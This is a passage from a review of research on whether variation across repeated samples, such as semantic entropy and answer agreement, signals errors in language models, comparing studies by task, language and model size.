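Commercial models show a similar floor. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model received 130 prompts, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs. Fifty prompts came from GSM8K (mathematical reasoning), fifty came from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that mixes recall and reasoning), and thirty asked for a specific format, such as three colours listed as a JSON array.

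The researchers drew five samples at temperature 0.7 and marked the majority answer. They call the entropy of the five answers "answer instability". The first row below gives their counts, and the other two follow from the coverage and accuracy they report at different cut-offs.

| How the five answers split | Pairs | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 421 | 9.5% |
| Four against one | about 69 | about 54% |
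| More divided | about 30 | about 79% |

Accuracy was 90.5% when all five sampled answers agreed, but only about 46% when four of the five agreed (an agreement of 0.8). Answering only when all five agreed raised overall accuracy from about 81% to 90.5% and left 81% of the prompts answered.

However, this rule misses the 40 of the 101 errors that were in the unanimous group. More samples would probably have exposed some of them, since a model that gives its majority answer 80% of the time will give it five times in a row in a third of cases.

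The pooled figures also overstate how well the method works. By task, the AUROC was 0.963 for format rules, 0.680 for mathematics and 0.656 for multiple choice. For format rules, software recorded only whether each output followed the rule, and the researchers computed entropy over these passes and failures. Anyone who can run that check already knows which outputs are wrong, so the format result doesn't show whether variance can find errors without a reference. Format prompts still supplied 30 of the 101 errors in the pooled figures.

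This may also explain the differences between the models. The AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 0.643 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the only model that broke no format rules, so its figure comes entirely from mathematics and multiple choice, and is close to the averages for those tasks. It also made only 14 errors, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.51 to 0.77. The mathematics figure is also uncertain, because the four models together made only 12 errors on GSM8K.

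Arana and colleagues describe instability as competitive with semantic entropy, but the comparison is not independent. Their version of semantic entropy also groups answers by the extracted number, letter or pass mark, and they acknowledge that the two measures are functionally equivalent on these tasks.

### Languages with less training data

Models know less in languages that are rare in their training text, and variance might be a poorer guide there too. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They tested two Mistral models (7B and 24B) and two Llama models (8B and 70B) on roughly 2,500 questions of each type, with 20 samples per question at temperature 1. These are the averages over the four models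 for two of the three question types, all of them factual recall:

| Language | Capitals: accuracy | Capitals: AUROC | Official languages: accuracy | Official languages: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.71 | 81% | 0.68 |
| German | 64% | 0.64 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.59 | 41% | 0.69 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.61 | 31% | 0.66 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.59 | 38% | 0.69 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that error detection declines much less than accuracy across languages. Their main evidence comes from classifiers trained on the models' activations, and their results for semantic entropy are mixed. Semantic entropy ranked errors about equally well in every official language, although accuracy in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu was half the English level or less.

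On capitals, AUROC fell from 0.71 in English to 0.59 in Urdu, while accuracy fell by 66%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the advantage over guessing fell from 0.21 to 0.09, a loss of 57%. That loss is much closer to the fall in accuracy, which is measured from zero, than the 17% drop in raw AUROC suggests.

Marking errors may account for part of the drop. The software accepted any answer that contained the reference answer. In a manual check, its marks matched a human's more than 95% of the time in English and about 88% of the time in the other languages. Its most common mistake was rejecting a correct place name because of a variant spelling. If a model repeats such a spelling in every sample, its correct, low-variance answer is marked wrong, which lowers the AUROC.

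The same study used translated multiple-choice questions from MMLU, but not in Urdu. On these questions, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers poorly even in English, with an average AUROC of 0.62 for science and technology subjects and 0.61 for the humanities. In Hindi and Bengali, the average was 0.56 or 0.57 for both subject groups.

### Repeated samples or a single answer?

Resampling costs ten or twenty times as much as answering once, so it should beat a score computed from one answer. The evidence conflicts. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compared 17 uncertainty scores on ten models and eight question sets. Semantic entropy used ten samples at temperature 1. Perplexity, one of the cheapest alternatives, measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were on average. The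 AUROCs for two of the models on five of the sets were:

| Question set | Llama 3 8B: semantic entropy | Llama 3 8B: perplexity | GPT-4o-mini: semantic entropy | GPT-4o-mini: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recall) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| NQ-Open (recall) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| BioASQ (recall) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
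| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

For these two models, perplexity had the higher AUROC in 13 of the 16 comparisons across all eight question sets. Villani and colleagues also propose a single-answer score that combines the average and the highest token entropy. Its ranking did not differ significantly from that of semantic entropy across all 80 combinations of model and question set.

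These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. On TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.826 for semantic entropy and 0.646 for a score based on the token probabilities of one answer. Several differences in design could contribute to the disagreement. Villani and colleagues put five example answers in each prompt, which probably made the replies shorter and more uniform. When wording varies little, token probabilities reflect mainly the content of the answer, and grouping by meaning adds less. In some of their sets, as few as 4% of answers were wrong, and the errors that remain on easy questions may be more consistent.

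The GSM8K AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54 probably have a different cause. The entailment model has to group whole worked solutions of up to 256 tokens, and it may separate two that reach the same number by different steps. Arana and colleagues compared only the final numbers on GSM8K and got an AUROC of 0.680. Extracting the answer before grouping therefore looks better for mathematics, though the models differed too.

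Datta and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a version of SelfCheckGPT that scores how well a model's main answer matches the short word sequences in its other samples. Neither was consistently better. Word matching had the higher average AUROC on English questions about capitals (0.74 versus 0.71), while semantic entropy had the higher average on Bengali questions about countries (0.70 versus 0.64).

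### Random samples, beam search and paraphrases

The semantic entropy results above all come from random samples, whose quality depends on temperature. Kuhn and colleagues tried several temperatures on TriviaQA and got the highest AUROC at 0.5. At lower temperatures the samples were too alike to reveal uncertainty, and at higher ones they were less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues, who sampled at 1, did not find their revised method particularly sensitive to such details. The number of samples matters less beyond about ten. Datta and colleagues compared 10, 15 and 20 samples on three models in all five languages, and the AUROC hardly changed.

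Beam search collects candidate answers without random draws. At each step it extends several partial answers and keeps those with the highest total probability. This produces a list of likely answers with no exact repeats, but the number of candidates with a given meaning no longer indicates how often the model would give that meaning. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model names Paris with probability 0.9, but only two of the three candidates mean Paris, so counting candidates gives an agreement of two-thirds.

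Beam candidates therefore need to be weighted by probability, as they are in the standard form of semantic entropy but not the discrete form, so they can't be used with commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities. The list of candidates also leaves out unlikely answers. If a model spreads its probability over dozens of birth years, five or ten candidates cover only a small part of the spread, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 would make the model look more certain than it is.

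Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question usually changes whether the answer is correct more often than resampling does. Paraphrases improve the AUROC for detecting errors only if they add more variation to wrong answers than to right ones. This could happen if one wording triggers the same error every time but other wordings produce different answers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method, but they varied only the seed in their own experiments.

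Rewording a question can also change a correct answer, and translation is an extreme form of rewording. In an example from Datta and colleagues, Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. A check that compared answers across languages would have flagged the correct English answer as unreliable.

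## Are smaller models both more variable and less accurate?

AUROC compares the right and wrong answers of a single model. It is a separate question whether the models that vary more on average also make more errors on average. Either pattern can hold without the other, as these four invented models show:

| Invented model | Majority answers right | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Average agreement |
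|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Large A | 80% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Small B | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Large B | 75% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Large A is less variable and more accurate than Small A, but agreement can't identify either model's errors, because each is as consistent when wrong as when right. The two B models have the same average agreement despite differing in accuracy, yet within each model, low agreement identifies every wrong answer. Evidence that small models are more variable and less accurate therefore helps someone choose a model, but not decide which of its answers to distrust.

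Some of the link between accuracy and variability across models is arithmetic. The share of samples that are right can't exceed agreement, which is the share that give the most common answer, so a model that is right in 80% of its samples must have an average agreement of at least 0.8. But an inaccurate model may vary a lot or hardly at all.

### Ten repetitions of two exams

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, the conference version of *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They asked a model each question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), requesting the letter of the correct option. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU with four options per question, and MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing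 exam. Both mix factual recall with reasoning.

A question counted as consistently answered if at least nine of its ten answers were the same (an agreement of 0.9 or more). This test is strict, since a model that gives its majority answer 90% of the time would still fail it on about a quarter of questions.

The study counts 26 models, but these are pairings of a model with an exam. There are 18 distinct models, eight of which took both exams. Only three are larger than 8B, and those three took only MMLU-Redux. These are the results for nine of the models on that exam:

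| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.3 | Consistent at 1.0 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B base | 24% | 46.5% | 3% | 33.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B base | 63% | 57.5% | 11% | 46.2% |
| Granite 3.1 8B instruct | 78% | 64.0% | 44% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 53% | 59.0% | 11% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 79% | 64.5% | 50% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 48.5% | 34% | 46.5% |
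| Mixtral 8x7B instruct | 99% | 70.0% | 98% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 80.5% | 94% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B instruct | 96% | 82.6% | 87% | 82.3% |

Pinhanez and colleagues found that small models typically answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently, usually at the lowest temperature. The three larger models were all more consistent and more accurate than every small one, at every temperature.

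Across 11 of the 12 models that took MMLU-Redux, the correlation between accuracy and the share of consistent answers is about 0.81 at temperature 0.3. (The twelfth, Granite 3.1 2B instruct, has the same printed figures as Granite 3.2 8B instruct, presumably a copying error.) But the smallest and largest models account for most of that correlation. Among the seven models with 7B or 8B parameters, it is only about 0.25. For example, DeepSeek 7B was much more consistent than the Llama 3 8B base model but much less accurate.

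Raising the temperature can also make a model more variable and less accurate, with no change in size. Going from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the Llama 3 8B base model's share of consistent answers from 53% to 11% and its accuracy from 59.0% to 42.8%. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. The consistency gap between the two sizes therefore depends on the temperature. Between Llama 3 8B instruct and Llama 3.3 70B, it was 19 percentage points at 0.3 and 44 at 1.0.

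The small and larger models also differ in more than size. Llama 3.3 70B is a later release than Llama 3 8B, with different post-training, and the exam results include no smaller model related to Qwen2.5 72B or Mixtral. Pinhanez and colleagues add that larger models are more likely to have been trained on the exam questions, which could raise both accuracy and consistency. Mixtral's figures need extra caution because its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points between repetitions at 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the other two. One failed run out of ten could explain this spread without lowering the consistency score.

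The cleanest comparison is between the two Granite 3.1 base models, which are from the same family and generation and are not instruction-tuned. On MMLU-Redux, the 2B model was far more variable and clearly less accurate than the 8B model.

### The pattern breaks on medical questions

On MedQA, the same pair gave a different result, as did the two instruction-tuned versions:

| Granite 3.1 version and temperature | 2B: consistent | 8B: consistent | 2B: accuracy | 8B: accuracy |
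|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 0.3 | 49% | 40% | 27.1% | 34.9% |
| Base, 1.0 | 19% | 16% | 21.7% | 23.4% |
| Instruct, 0.3 | 75% | 75% | 29.6% | 43.3% |
| Instruct, 1.0 | 40% | 39% | 24.4% | 36.8% |

The smaller model was less accurate in every row but never more variable. At 0.3, the 2B base model was more consistent than the 8B one.

At 0.3, the 2B model's consistent answers were right 19% of the time, about the same as the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The model may tend to choose a particular letter whatever the question, which would produce this result. Its low variance would then reflect that habit rather than medical knowledge.

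Llama 1 7B is a more extreme case. It answered 16% to 20% of the MedQA questions consistently, depending on the temperature, but got almost none of them right. Guessing would have got about 40 or 50 of them right. A lack of medical knowledge alone can't easily explain this result. The software may have counted replies without a valid answer letter as matching answers.

Models of about the same size also differed greatly from each other. The medical model medllama3-v20, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, answered 96% of MedQA questions consistently at 0.3, with an accuracy of 73.6%. Llama 3 8B itself was consistent on 72% of questions and 51.2% accurate, so fine-tuning raised both measures substantially without adding parameters. BioMistral 7B, another medical model, was consistent on 75% of questions but only 37.1% accurate. Ranking it against Llama 3 8B by variance alone would therefore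 put the less accurate model first.

### Lower uncertainty within families

Comparing sizes within a family removes some of these differences. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 uncertainty scores on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using questions from TriviaQA (factual recall), GSM8K (mathematical reasoning) and HumanEval (writing programs). Among the models whose internal probabilities were available, larger models had lower uncertainty on every score. Ou and colleagues call this an empirical scaling law.

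Five models across three families leave very few sizes per family, so the evidence supports the direction of the trend better than any exact relationship with model size. Some of the 21 scores compare repeated samples, as agreement does, while others use the token probabilities of one answer. The fall in all of them as size increases shows that larger models concentrate their probability more, but a model can also concentrate probability on wrong answers.

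An older experiment found a much smaller effect of model size. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) tested four sizes of Meta's original LLaMA on about 21,800 facts of 30 types, such as where a person died. Each fact was worded in several ways. A model might complete "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh but "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London. Consistency was the share of pairs of wordings for which the model chose the same answer from a fixed list, so it measures variation between wordings rather than between samples.

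| Model | Consistency across wordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Atlas 330M, with Wikipedia passages | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Atlas 330M, without them | 0.60 | 0.41 |

As expected, consistency and accuracy both rose with size, but a ninefold increase raised consistency by only 0.04 and accuracy by 0.08. Even the largest LLaMA gave different answers to 29% of the pairs. Some of these differences involve no error. The list of possible birthplaces includes both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model could switch between two true answers and count as inconsistent.

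Atlas, a model that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, matched or beat LLaMA 65B on both measures with about 1/200 of the parameters. Without the passages, it fell well below LLaMA 7B. Atlas's parameter count understates the knowledge available to it, but the result still suggests that small models vary on factual questions largely because they lack the facts. If small size caused the variation directly, supplying the passages should have helped much less.

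### A comparison that never measures truth

Model size appears to have a much stronger effect in *Token-Level Hallucination Detection via Variance in Language Models* (Kumar, 2025). Kumar drew three answers to each of 100 questions from GPT-Neo 125M, Falcon 1B and Mistral 7B at temperature 0.9. The share of "hallucinated" tokens was 72% for GPT-Neo, 65% for Falcon and 27% for Mistral.

But he counted a token as hallucinated whenever the variance of its log-probability across the three samples was above 0.5. No one checked the answers against a reference. The experiment therefore can't show that variance and errors fall together, because its hallucination count is itself a measure of variance.

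The score also differs from variance in meaning, because it compares the log-probabilities of the tokens at the same position in each sample. If a model alternates between "1912" and "1921" with probability 0.5 each, those tokens have the same log-probability, so the score at that position is zero even though the answers contradict each other. Conversely, two sentences with the same meaning can get a high score because their words fall in different positions. Kumar also reports a hallucination rate of about 60% for Mistral with a single sample, although his formula gives a variance of zero in that case.

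The experiment can't isolate the effect of model size, even on variance alone. The three models come from different developers and were trained differently. Kumar describes only Mistral as instruction-tuned, and he ran it at reduced numerical precision. Mistral's answers were also shorter, at about 24 tokens per question versus 40 for the two smaller models. In those smaller models, the share of flagged tokens rose above half after the twentieth token, so their longer answers probably raised their totals.

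### How size affects recall

Smaller models could be less accurate on factual questions because they have less room to store facts. If so, the gap should be largest for facts that appear rarely in training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

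SourceVerify, an automated service co-founded by Smith, searched for each of the 8,913 references and compared details such as title, authors and year. In an audit by the other authors, it agreed with human raters on 94.4% of ratings, and every disagreement involved a real work that it had failed to confirm. Each reference then got a quality score between 0 and 1 that combined the accuracy of its details with its relevance to the topic.

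Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 3,661 references from 16 of the models, with sizes from 1B to 405B:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is model size and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The paper describes P as the parameter count, but these constants give sensible results only if P is in billions.

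For the most and least common topics, the formula predicts these scores:

| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70B | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405B | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Doubling a model's size has the same predicted effect on its recall score as a ninefold increase in the number of works on the topic. The curve is steepest around a score of 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1, so extra size helps least when a model recalls almost nothing or already recalls nearly everything.

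Model size alone explains 42% of the differences in quality between the 384 combinations of model and topic, and size and topic together explain 60%. Much of the rest probably comes from training, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23. The study only observes existing models, whose training data may vary with their size. It also covers only one kind of fact, and the constants may differ for other kinds.

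Llama 3.1 405B could recall more obscure works than Llama 3.1 8B, which also supports the storage explanation. The references it recalled correctly had a median of 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for the 8B model.

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with superposition, the idea that a network stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them. The facts overlap, so recalling one brings interference from others. Frequent repetition in training strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference because it has more directions. In their simplified account, a model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference, and typical interference falls with the square root of the number of directions, so quadrupling the directions would halve it. They present this as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation, and other mechanisms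 could produce a similar curve.

The same account could explain why smaller models are often more variable. When a fact's signal is much stronger than the interference, one answer should get nearly all the probability, but when the two are close, several answers may have similar probabilities, and repeated samples would differ. Smith and colleagues didn't test this. They ran the 16 models once at temperature zero, so their experiment measured accuracy but not variation between samples.

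Results from the weakest models tested also suggest that the relationship between variability and accuracy may not be linear. When the signal is very low, models can fall back on common patterns. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, only 22 of which SourceVerify could confirm. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

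The tendencies that cause repetition within one list of references could also make a very weak model's separate samples alike, although the two kinds of repetition are different. If so, variance might be low for facts a model has learned well, higher for those it has partly learned, and lower again for some it hasn't learned at all. The Granite results on MedQA would fit this pattern, although those questions test reasoning as well as recall.

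### Variation in leading models

The best current models are much more accurate than those in the repetition study, and most vary less. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 18 of them on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The exam consists mainly of visual tasks, puzzles and rule-following, with almost no factual recall. It overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed.

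Each model answered every prompt six times at its default settings. The companies don't publish parameter counts for these models, so the comparison is between product tiers. In the table, a mixed result means that four tries at one prompt included both right and wrong answers. The rate of mixed results is the chance of at least one right answer in four tries minus the chance of four right answers, both as reported by Kelly and colleagues.

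| Model | Tier | Accuracy on one try | Mixed results in four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Top | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Fast | 74.8% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Top | 95.6% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | Fast | 68.7% | 31.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Top | 93.4% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | Fast | 83.6% | 13.1% |

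At all three companies, the cheaper model was both less accurate and more variable. However, OpenAI's two models come from different releases, as do Google's, so the models in each pair differ in more than tier. Mixed results also don't capture any variation among wrong answers.

Higher-tier models didn't always do better within each company either. Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon was slightly more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon (96.8%) and had fewer mixed results (2.3%), although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did slightly better than the higher-tier Claude Opus 5.5 on both measures. Opus refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures.

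They also grouped the prompts into 136 families, each with one original prompt and three close variants. Their main score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts correctly four times each, for 16 right answers out of 16. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 18.6%. This score combines accuracy with variance. Suppose a model always gets three of the prompts in a family right. Its score for that family is zero if it fails the fourth prompt on all six tries, and one third if it fails only once. On average, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times.

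The amount of written-out reasoning also affected the score. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning tokens and 44.7% at high effort. Size can't explain that gap, because both results come from the same model.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, provides the nearest evidence on how leading chatbots answer factual questions. Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and only a handful of cases were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

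Full Fact describes other faults as recurring. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot repeats errors like these every day, asking again won't reveal them. Differences between days may also reflect more than output variance, because a company may have updated its chatbot in between.

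## Does the signal get stronger or weaker in larger models and other model families?

Larger models usually make fewer errors, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether their variance is a better or worse guide to the errors that remain. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy ranked answers better as model size increased. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement was a weaker guide for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 than for the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. Size had little effect, or an irregular one, in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* and in three wider comparisons: *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026), *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) and *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026).

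| Study | Models | Task | Measure | As size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT, 2.7B to 30B | Factual recall, reading comprehension | AUROC of semantic entropy | Rises |
| *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Factual recall | AUROC of semantic entropy | No clear trend |
| Pandey and colleagues | Qwen3 and gpt-oss, 4B to 120B | Reasoning, and exams that mix it with recall | AUROC of semantic entropy | Irregular |
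| Seifi and colleagues | InternVL and Qwen-VL, 2B to 72B | Questions about images (recall and reasoning mixed) | AUROC of a graded semantic entropy | Flat on average, but up in one family and down in another |
| Yeh and colleagues | Six families, 7B to 70B | Facts in biographies | AUROC of token probabilities, without resampling | Flat, with one exception |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 nano, mini and full (sizes unpublished) | Science exam (mixed), competition mathematics (reasoning) | Correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer | Rises, then falls |

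### Size and difficulty

Kuhn and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of model sizes, using four base models from Meta's OPT family (2.7B, 6.7B, 13B and 30B). On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose steadily with size and reached 0.83 at 30B. Its lead over entropy computed on wordings also grew with size.

These models are weak by current standards, though. Even OPT 30B got only 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions right. Farquhar and colleagues used the revised method on later, instruction-tuned models and found averages between 0.78 and 0.81 across sizes from 7B to 70B.

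Difficulty could explain why a rise stops. Suppose a test has two kinds of question. When the model knows the answer, its agreement is 0.95 and it is right 95% of the time. When it doesn't, its agreement is 0.3 and it is right 30% of the time. Now let the model learn more of the answers without changing in any other way:

| Share of questions the model knows | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | 0.63 |
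| 50% | 62.5% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 88.5% | 0.79 |
| 97% | 93.1% | 0.65 |

Variance best separates right answers from wrong ones when the share of questions the model can reliably answer is neither very low nor very high. If that share is 10%, about three-quarters of its right answers are correct by chance, and these have the same low agreement as nearly all of its wrong ones. At 97%, about 70% of the wrong answers are occasional errors on questions the model can reliably answer, so they have the same high agreement as nearly all of the right ones.

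Agreement is perfectly calibrated in every row, so a larger model can have a higher AUROC on a hard exam and a lower one on an easy exam without any change in how accurately its variance reflects its knowledge. OPT's accuracy rises to about 50%, which fits the rising part of this curve. The example is too simple to predict a real model's score, but in most of these studies accuracy changes along with size, so their results can't separate the effects of accuracy and size.

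### Resampling and rewording in Gemma 3

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* tests five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B) on TriviaQA and computes semantic entropy in two ways. It measures sampling variation across five answers to the same wording, drawn at temperature 0.7. It measures input variation across five paraphrases of the question, written by GPT-5-nano, with one greedy answer to each.

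Neither score had a clear trend with size. But sampling variation predicted failure better in the 1B model, while input variation (from rewording) predicted it better in the 12B and 27B models. At 27B, the AUROC was 0.64 for sampling variation and 0.76 for input variation. The two were about equal in Llama 3 8B, at 0.73 and 0.71 respectively.

One explanation is that a larger model gives the same answer each time it sees the same wording, so resampling misses errors that rewording exposes. The temperature may also contribute. If a larger model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, sampling at 0.7 leaves less variation to measure than sampling at 1 would, and five samples can easily miss the variation that remains.

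Each kind of variation also provides some information that the other doesn't. Among TriviaQA questions sorted into low, middle and high groups on each score, the failure rate was 17% where both scores were low and 83% where both were high.

It is not entirely clear how the answers were marked. The main text describes a word-overlap rule (Rouge-L of at least 0.3), while the appendix describes a test of whether the answer and the reference entail each other. This matters most for GSM8K, the mathematical reasoning set, where Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.38 for sampling and 0.33 for rewording. Those scores would mean that its right answers varied more than its wrong ones.

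That result is hard to trust because the calibration errors for the same scores are 0.86 and 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. Errors that large require nearly all the uncertainty scores to be at one end of the scale and the failure rate to be at the other. Either the model failed almost every problem while its samples agreed, or it solved almost every problem while its samples seemed to differ. Both possibilities suggest a fault in how long worked solutions were marked or grouped, rather than a real effect in large models.

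### Opposite directions in one experiment

Pandey and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They drew ten samples per question from three sets. Big-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Both of these exams mix recall and reasoning. The AUROCs of semantic entropy for five of the seven models were:

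| Model | Big-Bench Hard | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss 20B (OpenAI) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss 120B (OpenAI) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, the AUROC rose by 0.11 on GPQA and fell by 0.12 on MMLU-Pro, so the apparent effect of size depends on the exam. Chance probably accounts for part of both changes, since each figure comes from at most 300 questions. The GPQA figure for the 20B model also leaves out 18 of the 198 questions. Averaged over the three question sets, the two models' AUROCs are almost equal.

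The same thing happens between families. Seifi and colleagues tested twelve multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on six sets of questions about pictures. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 and marked a separate answer drawn at 0.1. Their best sampling score was kernel language entropy, a version of semantic entropy in which two answers can match partly instead of only fully or not at all. Averaged over the six sets, its AUROCs were:

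| Family | 2B | 7B or 8B | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 (26B) |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 (38B) |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 (72B) |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 (32B) |

The two Qwen families come from the same developer, but the signal got stronger with size in the older one and weaker in the newer one. The contrast is sharper on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. From the smallest model to the largest, the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in Qwen2-VL and fell from 0.80 to 0.67 in Qwen3-VL. Seifi and colleagues used 2,017 of these questions, so changes that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

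One reported drawback of sampling is that, on multiple-choice questions, all ten samples often contain the same option. On ScienceQA, the ten samples fell into only 1.4 groups on average. Entropy is zero whenever all the samples match, so it can't rank those questions against each other, and a more consistent model will have more of them.

### Higher agreement without higher accuracy

Ding's results are the strongest evidence that the signal can weaken as models get larger. In the study, 53 students on a graduate computer science course gave the GPT-4.1 models questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The students drew 50 samples at temperature 1 each time they posed a question, producing 5,300 sets (265,000 samples) across 394 questions.

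Each student compared two conditions on the same questions: nano with mini, mini with the full GPT-4.1, or mini with and without instructions to reason step by step. For each set of samples, Ding recorded how much the answers agreed and whether the majority answer was right, then computed the rank correlation between the two. The correlation is 0 when they are unrelated and positive when higher agreement tends to go with right answers.

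To compare these correlations with the other studies, they can be converted to AUROCs. If p is the share of majority answers that are right and ρ is the rank correlation, then

AUROC = 0.5 + ρ / √(12p(1 − p))

provided that no two sets have exactly the same agreement. Ties bring the true value closer to 0.5, so the last column below slightly overstates the AUROC. The ranges for mini cover the three groups of students who used it without step-by-step instructions.

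| Exam and model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Rank correlation | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| GPQA: mini | 0.80–0.83 | 51–52% | 0.26–0.35 | 0.65–0.70 |
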